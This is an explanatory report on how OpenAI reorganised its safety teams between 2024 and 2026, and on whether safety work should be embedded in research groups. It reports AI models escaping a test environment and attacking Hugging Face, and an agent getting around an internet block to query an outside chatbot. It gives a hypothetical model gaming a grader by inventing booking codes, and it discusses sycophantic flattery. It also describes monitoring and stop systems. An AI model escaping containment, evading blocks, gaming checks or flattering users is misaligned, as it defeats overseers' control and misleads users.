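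Model policy, a safety research team led by Andrea Vallone, worked on the related problem of how ChatGPT should respond to people who were in distress or becoming too dependent on it. The team led an October 2025 report for which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. The report estimated that more than a million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI said an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in conversations about mental health crises by 65 to 80%.

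When Model Behavior moved to post-training, model policy stayed on the safety side of the company, so closely related questions fell under two chains of command. For example, if a lonely user says that ChatGPT is the only one who understands him, the reply must not be too cold, which is a personality question for Model Behavior, or encourage his dependence, which is a question for model policy.

Vallone announced internally that she would leave at the end of 2025. OpenAI was looking for a replacement, and in the meantime her team would report directly to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Heidecke had also left by August 2026. The work clearly continued after Vallone announced her departure, but it is less clear who became responsible for it after Heidecke left.

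### Who owns the Model Spec

In February 2025, Jang and Laurentia Romaniuk, both on the Model Behavior team, explained a new version of the Model Spec to the press. A year later, Jason Wolfe did much of the explaining. OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) describes Wolfe as a member of the Alignment team and the Spec as about 100 pages long.

Wolfe also helped write the tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a set of scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI found broad improvement across its models over time, but acknowledged that older models are at a small disadvantage because they are tested against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

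This suggests that the job of presenting the Spec publicly moved from Model Behavior to alignment research, while personality work moved to post-training. Several departments still have to approve the text, so the Alignment team doesn't own it. That keeps the Spec from depending on one team the way Brundage's advisory work depended on him. But when dozens of people share a document, it is harder to tell who should insist that a model follows it.

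OpenAI deliberately separates writing the Model Spec from training models to follow it. The company calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes what a model should do but not how to train the model to do it. A rule can therefore remain in the Spec while post-training staff decide how much effort to put into teaching it.

### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, following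 social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. He considered them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Under the new text, a model should consider what people would want if they had all the relevant information and time to reflect, but not decide for them. If a user asks an agent to send an angry email, the agent can point out that he may regret it. If he still wants to send it, the agent shouldn't refuse because it predicts that he will change his mind. OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" is failing to use its abilities where people most need them. The flattery of April 2025 was an example of this failure.

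Under a new section, models should also support human oversight, accept correction and shutdown, and report signs that they or other systems are misaligned. Mowshowitz welcomed this but regretted a change to the rule on controlling the unintended side effects of a model's actions. The rule went from root level, where neither users nor developers can switch it off, to a user-level default, which a user can override by saying so.

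For example, suppose a woman asks an agent to free some space on an office computer and tells it not to worry about what else the deletions might affect. Under the old rule, the agent still had to take those effects into account. The new default gives her instruction more weight, although the rules against serious harm still apply. Mowshowitz reported that, according to an AI model he consulted, the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that models must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. Without that rule, an agent that mistakes the office computer for a simulation might delete her colleagues' files.

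OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style, the part of the Spec closest to Model Behavior's old speciality. The February 2025 version had a section called "Be approachable", which OpenAI said at the time described a warm, empathetic and helpful default manner. OpenAI had already said in March 2026 that one reason to remove such guidance is that some rules make up for a model's limitations and become unnecessary as it improves. For instance, the Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but later models learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

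Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had removed more than style. In two of the affected sections, OpenAI had told models to love humanity and to be curious, and he wanted those instructions to have higher priority. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire", he wrote. Care, one of the five values, partly overlaps with these instructions, but a model could follow every professional norm and still be fairly dull to talk to.

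Even with the guidance retired, the people who build the model's training data and reward models still have to choose its manner, and the public can't read their work. In 2025 a user who found GPT-5 cold could look up the Spec, see that OpenAI wanted its models to be warm, and complain that this one wasn't. With less written guidance on manner, users will find it harder to tell a fault from a deliberate choice.

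*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Spec still tells models not to flatter people by saying what they seem to want to hear. OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, said it was testing new ways to teach them its values, and asked the public where they disagreed with it.

### What became of each task

In the table below, "changed" means similar work continued with a different purpose, audience or measure of success. "Untraceable" means there is no public account of where the people or the work went.

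| Original team | Work or people | Result | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Economic research | Changed | Chief economist's team, with a larger role in policy |
| AGI Readiness | Red teaming and system cards | Continued | Other OpenAI teams |
| AGI Readiness | Policy research | Changed; partly moved outside | Partly Strategic Futures; some researchers left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice to the board | Untraceable | No publicly known successor |
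| AGI Readiness | "Levels of AI" paper | Unclear | Unfinished when Brundage left |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Moved outside | AVERI |
| AGI Readiness | Other members | About half moved outside | The rest took other jobs at OpenAI |
| Mission Alignment | Members and their projects | Untraceable | "Similar work" in unnamed OpenAI teams |
| Mission Alignment | Chief futurist's studies | Changed | Several subjects now covered by Strategic Futures |
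| Model Behavior | Personality work | Changed | Agent Post-Training, with a wider remit |
| Model Behavior | Joanne Jang | Moved outside | Left OpenAI by July 2026 |
| Model Behavior | OAI Labs, founded by Jang | Untraceable | Unknown after Jang's departure |
| Model Behavior | Its share of the Model Spec | Continued | Many departments; an Alignment researcher often presents it |
| Model policy, a separate team | Replies to people in distress | Continued | Safety systems; later leadership unclear |

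## What happened to OpenAI's larger safety teams?

Most of OpenAI's safety staff worked outside AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior, in larger groups that date from 2023. Dave Willner stepped down as head of trust and safety that July, and OpenAI gave up looking for a replacement. According to reporting by The Information summarised in *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company instead divided the work among three groups. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment worked on AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness assessed the risks of OpenAI's models.

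By the end of 2026, OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment and put its safety teams under a vice president of research. It was disputing a newspaper report that it had disbanded Preparedness.

### Superalignment

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 under chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The company pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Alignment researchers need computing power because much of their work involves training models and finding out what goes wrong. An experiment that takes a week on 1,000 chips takes about ten weeks on 100, and by then the company may have moved on to another model.

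The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added more. For example, if a company sets aside 20,000 of its 100,000 chips, it gives up a fifth of its capacity, but once it has 400,000 chips, the same 20,000 are only a twentieth. Even so, the team never got the computing power it was promised, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete.

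Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to spend more of its effort on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety and AI's effects on society, according to Bizfocushub's *Another safety team is disbanded by OpenAI*. He worried that the company was not on track to solve these problems.

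Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had largely disappeared from view since the board's failed attempt to remove Altman six months earlier, so his departure may have had more to do with that conflict than with the team's resources.

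On 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research. The company had begun moving members to other projects weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks*, an AFP report in Trends MENA. If that is right, the departure of the team's leaders was not the only reason OpenAI broke it up.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a statement from himself and Altman. Among other things, they wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities so that the world could prepare better. This point had little to do with Leike's complaint about how the company divided its resources.

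On 28 May, eleven days after Bloomberg's report, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards, Fortune (2024) reported. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was training its next frontier model. This board committee can now halt releases, but it was no substitute for Superalignment, because researchers still have to invent the methods for finding out whether a model is under control. The committee was also not very independent at first. Its original members included Altman and several senior employees. Altman had left it by September 2024, when OpenAI named the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter as its chair.

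### Counting the safety staff

The best-known estimate of how many safety staff OpenAI lost comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024) that of about 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety, only about 16 remained that August. Goldman's article, *Exodus at OpenAI*, names ten of the people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike. This makes a loss of about 14 plausible, although the total is still one former employee's estimate.

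Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but he could not speak for all of them. He also said that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. Brundage also complained about publishing constraints when he resigned two months later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI's risks was crucial.

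Kokotajlo said some members of Superalignment stayed and moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The fall from 30 to 16 therefore counts only departures from the company, not changes in the work of those who stayed.

The next public figure came from Kolter, who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he listed these groups:

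- Safety Systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations.
- Preparedness, which deals with the Preparedness Framework.
- Alignment, which helps train models to "align with human values".
- Model policy, which develops the Model Spec.
- Other teams that focus on investigations.

Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of Superalignment's and AGI Readiness's research. It is unclear from reports of his testimony how much of that research continued or which parts had ended. Kolter chairs the committee that oversees safety decisions, so he should know the organisation well, but he was speaking at a trial in which OpenAI had to defend its record.

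Kolter and Kokotajlo counted different people, so Kolter's figure doesn't show that the safety staff grew from 16 to 200. Kokotajlo counted those who worked on the dangers of future AGI, while Kolter's total covers safety of every kind, including guardrails for current products. An engineer who stops ChatGPT from writing malware would be one of Kolter's 200 but probably not one of Kokotajlo's 30. Kolter is not reported to have said how many of the 200 work on AGI safety, so it is unclear whether that work has recovered since 2024.

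Kolter also did not mention post-training, where the researchers who inherited Model Behavior's work are. The omission is odd because OpenAI came to treat flattery as a safety issue after April 2025. If those researchers are also missing from the 200, the total leaves out some people whose work affects users' safety.

Mission Alignment and Model Behavior had about 20 members between them, compared with Kolter's 200. The size of AGI Readiness is unknown. But headcount is a poor guide to what OpenAI lost by closing these teams, because advice to the board may depend on one person the board trusts.

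### The merger of July 2026

OpenAI changed the management of its safety staff twice in 2026. In the spring, Altman handed responsibility for safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and for security to Brockman, according to a report by The Information that Intelligibberish relayed in *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*.

In July Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment and a vice president of research. Her title would become vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led other safety teams, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Zeff reported this in WIRED, partly from Chen's memo.

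In his memo, Chen attributed the change to much faster model training and shorter gaps between releases, which meant that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, he said safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

The point about coordination is plausible. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and its safety staff need four weeks to test each one. If it starts releasing a model every month, they are always testing, and a problem they find late in one model delays their work on the next. They would save time if researchers warned them early about what a new model was likely to be good at. But OpenAI chose to release models faster, and it could also have reduced the problem by slowing down. Chen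 did not discuss that option in the passages WIRED quoted.

Good testing was needed. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that same week and acknowledged that it showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

Chen had made much the same argument in August 2025, when he moved Model Behavior into Post Training under Max Schwarzer, whose group trained the models. The safety teams, however, went to Glaese, who had been leading alignment. She probably understands their work better than most managers would, though she is also responsible for research that has to produce new models.

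The July merger also made less difference than it might seem, because Safety had already reported to the chief research officer for several months. The main effect was apparently to put one more manager between Chen and the head of Safety Systems. Zeff gives no reason for Heidecke's departure, and the timing alone doesn't show that Heidecke objected to the new structure. Achiam announced the same week that he was leaving too.

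### Preparedness before the dispute

Preparedness went through several leaders and at least one reorganisation before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 to address catastrophic risks, including nuclear threats, according to *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI* (Roth, 2023). Its first framework also covered cyberattacks, persuasion, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own.

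In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning and did not announce the move. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became, in his own words, "an intern" on a healthcare team.

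OpenAI told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work. It had also put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee then led by Sandhini Agarwal. The company seems to have changed its mind later that year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness within Safety Systems, who would identify possible threats, test models for dangerous abilities and set risk thresholds. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to take the job in February 2026.

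Preparedness never had the final say over a release under the current rules. In the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The rules depend on how capable the model is:

| Capability | What OpenAI must do |
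|---|---|
| High | Sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing the model |
| Critical | Also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had kept the team but narrowed its task by dropping a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. The promise mattered because someone who obtained a model might train it further in the same way, and a test of the ordinary version could miss the abilities it gained.

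### The dispute of August 2026

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given its duties to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had strong research leaders for each area of risk, all of whom reported to Jain.

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original claim and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. TNW added the denial above its unchanged article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

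| | Financial Times report | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | Yes |
| Who handles the different risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate people for biological and cyber risks | Separate research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement |
| Does Scandinaro still lead it? | No | No, as Engadget understands it |
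| Does the work continue? | Yes | Yes |

The two sides therefore agree on most of the practical arrangement. They also agree that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI, where he now studies the implications of self-improving AI.

OpenAI and the newspaper disagree partly about what counts as a team. It is fair to call this a team if the three research leaders share a plan, meet regularly and can move staff from one risk to another, but little of the team remains except its name if each leader works in a different group and only Jain sees all the results. Neither has published enough detail to settle this.

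It seems clear that Preparedness no longer has a full-time head, since its research leaders report to someone who runs all of Safety Systems. This could matter when risks combine. If a model scored just below the threshold for concern in both cybersecurity and biology, each leader might pass it, while someone who studied both results could ask whether the two abilities together made it more dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group could still catch this, because it oversees the whole framework.

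The report caused alarm mainly because, shortly before the reported closure, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brockman said that OpenAI's technical progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and then joined its competitor Anthropic, repeated his accusation that OpenAI was neglecting safety for "shiny products".

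OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework. In early August it slowed its next model, Astra, because the model's hacking abilities might reach the framework's Critical level. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that they had, making Astra the first model OpenAI had given this rating. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without human guidance along the way.

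OpenAI was therefore still testing models for catastrophic risks and was still willing to act on an unwelcome result. This is good evidence that the work continued through the summer, but weaker evidence that the new arrangement works as well as the old one, because the tests and the people who ran them had probably been there before July.

The framework gives the company's leadership the authority to declare a model too dangerous. TNW therefore overstated Preparedness's power when it suggested that a named team had previously made that decision and that outsiders could hold the team to account. But a named head who had run the tests would have been easier to question about them than three research leaders whom OpenAI did not identify.

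### The head of ethics

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in the same month as the dispute. She had started in August 2025, Calcalist reported, and stayed less than a year. Lists of departures soon included her with Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal. Engadget wrote that Bakalar's and Heidecke's departures had raised concerns that OpenAI was putting growth ahead of safety.

Bakalar's case adds little to the comparison because few details are public. Neither Axios nor Calcalist explains why she left, describes her work or mentions a team under her. Several commercial executives also left OpenAI that summer, so her departure may have had nothing to do with ethics. Knowing whether OpenAI filled the post would be more revealing, but neither outlet names a successor.

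### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI brought in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about disputes, conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and publication.

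This programme goes further than the external red teaming Brundage's teams started, because the new assessors also examine the systems meant to catch a model's misbehaviour. It resembles the outside checking Brundage now works on, but OpenAI set up the programme itself and calls this phase a pilot.

### Which features recur

| Change | Leader | Staff | OpenAI's explanation | How it became public |
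|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Both leaders resigned | Moved to various research projects | Integration with wider research | Bloomberg report |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Resigned | Moved to various teams; about half left | None | Brundage's post |
| Model Behavior, August 2025 | Started a new group at OpenAI | Moved to Post Training | Closer to model development | TechCrunch report on a memo |
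| Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Became chief futurist | Moved to various teams | Routine reorganisation | Platformer report |
| Safety teams, July 2026 | Head of Safety Systems left | Stayed in safety teams under a new manager | Better coordination and earlier influence | WIRED report on a memo |
| Preparedness, July 2026 | Moved to other research at OpenAI | Disputed | Denies disbanding the team; deeper integration | Financial Times report |

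Each team's leader stepped down at about the time of the change, but this did not necessarily cause it. OpenAI was apparently breaking up Superalignment before Leike and Sutskever left, and it had moved Economic Research out of AGI Readiness before Brundage announced his resignation.

The public also learned of each change from a journalist or a departing leader. OpenAI announced Superalignment and Preparedness when it created them, and Altman announced Achiam's appointment, but the company has been much quieter about reorganising such teams. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were hard to follow even from inside, because information stayed within separate groups. OpenAI's quietness about reorganisations helps explain the August dispute over Preparedness, since there would have been less to argue about if the company had published the new arrangement in July.

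OpenAI has justified its changes to technical teams mainly by the need for integration. It gave this reason for Superalignment, Model Behavior and the July merger, and Brockman repeated it in August. The company did not give this reason for the end of AGI Readiness, where it would have made less sense because a team that advises the board gains little from sitting closer to the engineers.

The smaller cases lack other features of the larger ones. Only Superalignment had a public promise of computing power that OpenAI reportedly broke, and only Leike accused the company so directly when he left. Brundage criticised the limits on publishing but recommended OpenAI as a place to work, and neither Achiam nor Jang is known to have attacked the company when their teams closed.

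The larger groups also have more protection because OpenAI has committed in writing to some of their work. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for dangerous models regardless of who runs the tests, so if the team disappeared, other staff would have to take over its work or the company would visibly break its own rules. No published rule required OpenAI to have a senior adviser on AGI readiness or a head of mission alignment. Model Behavior had some protection, because OpenAI had promised after the April 2025 update to test for sycophancy before launches, but it had not promised to keep the team that noticed the problem.

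## Does safety work lose force inside a research group?

By August 2026, most of OpenAI's known safety teams reported to a research executive. OpenAI argues that safety work is more effective when done close to model development, while its critics argue that people lose the power to object when their manager is also responsible for delivering a model. Both can be right, because safety work ranges from advising directors to adjusting a reward signal.

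### The case for embedded work

People who favour embedding safety staff in research groups say that those staff learn about problems sooner. Mark Chen used this argument when he merged the safety teams into research in July 2026. Suppose a company is training a model to book hotels, and its automatic grader accepts any six-character confirmation code. In the second week the model learns to invent the codes. A safety researcher who sees the scores every day may notice that the model reports too many successful bookings for August, a busy month, and fix the grader in an afternoon. A separate team that receives the finished model eight weeks later may find that it now invents reference numbers on every form it fills in.

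But people who see a fault every day can also get used to it. And a company can give a team early information without moving the team. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let the outside assessors at METR examine intermediate versions of a model and monitoring records from its largest reinforcement learning run. A company that can give outsiders this access can also give it to a separate team of employees.

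Embedded staff can also change the training themselves, whereas a team outside research can only ask for changes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour and training its models to be more honest about their actions. Some safety measures are also expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, which would mean another $10 million for a company that spends $50 million on running models for research. An executive in charge of both research and safety can approve that spending without a negotiation between departments.

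The same executive can cancel it just as easily, for instance when a rival releases a better model. If a researcher adjusts a reward signal to make a model more honest, their manager may want the old signal back because it gave higher scores. A separate team would be freer to argue against restoring it, though it might still lose the argument.

The remaining argument for embedding safety work in research groups is that it makes researchers responsible for safety. If one department owns safety, researchers elsewhere may treat it as somebody else's job, whereas a researcher who must show that her own experiment is contained has to think about how it could escape. The danger is that when 50 people share a duty, no one person is responsible for it, and each can reasonably assume that a colleague has done the necessary checks.

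### The case for standalone teams

A standalone team's main advantage is its freedom to object. A researcher whose manager decides both her promotion and the launch date has a reason to play down a serious problem. A leader outside the group can take the same problem to the chief executive without asking permission from the people who caused it.

A standalone team's freedom is limited because its members still answer to the same chief executive, follow the same confidentiality rules and often own shares in the company. Model Behavior had its own leader in April 2025, and OpenAI still released the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

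Standalone teams also find it easier to work on distant problems. A group that builds models will usually fix a bug in the model due next week before it studies systems that may exist in five years. But a team whose results nobody needs this year is easy to neglect or close, as Superalignment's reported trouble getting computing power suggests. Protected time for long-term work may matter more than a separate team. A research group can provide that time, and Joshua Achiam said OpenAI's did, but its managers have to keep protecting it when they are behind schedule.

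Finally, a standalone team gives a problem a named owner. TNW made this argument in its report on the disputed closure of Preparedness, but also gave the best reply, that a central team can become a place where "warnings go to be filed rather than acted on". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when Preparedness still had a full-time head. This is only weak evidence against named owners, because OpenAI's security staff were probably more responsible for keeping research models off the internet. A named owner still makes it easier to find out afterwards what went wrong.

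### Evidence from other organisations

Interviews with people who do similar work at technology companies support the worry about deadlines. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people, many of whom were responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. Their companies organised work around launches, so ethics work had to compete with release dates. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also cut these workers off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. These conditions made it personally risky to raise a problem.

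The finding about reorganisations weakens OpenAI's argument. A merger may put safety staff next to the right engineers, but it can also break up working relationships that took a year to build. Preparedness alone had at least three heads in under three years.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Many described work that began only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and said responsibility fell to whoever was willing to take it. This supports the objection that when a duty is shared, nobody may be responsible for it.

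Neither study directly compares embedded staff with standalone teams, and many of the problems they cover, such as bias in ordinary products, are less dramatic than a model escaping human control. The interviews for the 2021 study also predate ChatGPT. OpenAI has more safety staff than most companies and written rules for dangerous models, so its safety staff may be in a stronger position. Still, the flattery episode closely fits what the interviewees described, because OpenAI gave the testers' doubts less weight than a measurement.

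The clearest argument for independence is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003. The shuttle broke up, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers by then saw it as a maintenance problem.

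The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its 2003 report that safety representatives had attended the important meetings but had gone along with the analysis instead of challenging it. Their early knowledge, which embedding is supposed to provide, made no difference.

The board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical requirements, and nobody else could grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

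The board cared more about who paid these engineers and what they could refuse than about where they sat. NASA later adopted a system in which an engineer with technical authority can work on a project every day but report to managers outside it.

By this standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is too weak, because the company's leadership, which also sets the schedule, can reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee comes closer to meeting the standard, since it belongs to the Foundation's board and has no product to deliver. But NASA had a long list of fixed requirements, so everyone could see when a manager wanted an exception. An AI company writes many of its requirements while still learning what a new model can do, and an authority far from the research might write bad ones.

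Software security is often cited as an example of successful embedding. TNW wrote that plenty of security organisations had moved their work into engineering teams and called it an improvement, but didn't name any. Microsoft is one case to check. In 2002, after several damaging attacks on its products, it stopped developing new Windows features for weeks while about 8,500 people looked for security faults. It then made security part of every stage of development, from design to testing.

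*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005), by Lipner and Howard, who worked on the new process at Microsoft, reports that Windows 2000 needed 62 serious security bulletins and Windows Server 2003 needed 24 over a comparable period after release. The comparison is Microsoft's own, and attackers may not have tried equally hard both times, but the difference is large.

Product engineers did much of this work themselves, but Microsoft also kept a central security team that gave each product group an adviser and did a final review before release. Microsoft's success is therefore evidence for combining embedded work with an outside check, but it is little evidence of whether embedding alone would work.

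In 2014 Microsoft broke up Trustworthy Computing, the group responsible for much of its security policy, and moved the staff into other departments. In 2023 hackers linked to China got into the email accounts of senior US officials through a Microsoft service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the company's security culture "inadequate" in its 2024 report. The panel did not blame the reorganisation, and too much else had changed in nine years to infer a link from the timing. Microsoft then appointed deputy security chiefs for its engineering divisions, under a council led by the company's chief information security officer, again combining security staff inside departments with central oversight.

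Security faults are also easier to count than misaligned behaviour. Attackers find them and companies publish bulletins about them, so a team can see within a year or two whether it is improving. People who train models to be honest have no equivalent record, so an embedded team could get worse at the job for a long time before anyone noticed.

### Powers that don't depend on a team

Which team safety staff belong to matters less if a committee or a written rule can stop a model. OpenAI has used such powers, and it also stopped or delayed its own work several times in 2026.

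| Date | Work affected | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2026 | Two model releases | Formal requests from the Safety and Security Committee |
| July and August 2026 | Some research involving code and internet tools, then two weeks of reinforcement learning | The attack on Hugging Face and early results on Astra's hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model got around the block on internet access |
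| Late September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns among OpenAI's researchers |

The committee has had the authority to delay launches since September 2024, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. In May 2026 its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", Lopatto and Field reported. They did not report which models or how long the delays lasted. The word "requested" also leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI had to comply.

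The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than read reports. But its members don't run the experiments, so they can act on a worrying result only if a staff member brings it to them, and that person may work for the manager who wants to launch.

The slowdown of August 2026 was larger and is much better documented. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed this work case by case before letting it resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra's hacking abilities might be Critical, and from then on it required monitoring whenever the model was used with tools. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August while researchers tested the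 safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The Preparedness Framework's rule for Critical models gave it a reason to accept both, and the rule applied whether or not Preparedness still existed as a team. OpenAI did not name the people who made the decision, so the slowdown doesn't show whether a standalone team would have acted sooner.

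The August post also contains some evidence in favour of integration. When OpenAI moved its experiments to more secure systems, it put safety and alignment work first in the queue. A research organisation can make that decision itself, whereas a separate safety team would have had to persuade whoever controlled the computers.

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company said its researchers had raised the concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). By then the safety teams had been reporting to a research executive for more than two months. The decision is the best evidence that people in OpenAI's research organisation can still delay a product.

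But objecting was unusually easy at the time, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the public and OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had released another doubtful model so soon. A better test of the merged organisation would be a quiet year in which a competitor is ahead and the only evidence against a launch is a tester's bad feeling.

In August, TNW had instead proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause itself or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI did well on that measure, publicly announcing both the August slowdown and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

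### The procedures of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI described its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now goes through three stages: research in isolated systems, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public. It must pass a safety review before each move, and reviewers assess both the model and the safeguards around it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI can stop the training or hold back the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

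The review before staff use is particularly important because a model at that stage can access the internet, OpenAI's source code and the company's Slack messages. It could do serious damage even if it never became a product, and a team that tested only finished products would be too late to prevent that.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so stopping a model doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build a stop button. If Control Room fails, the research models stop.

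The speed of this system is only part of the problem. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours.

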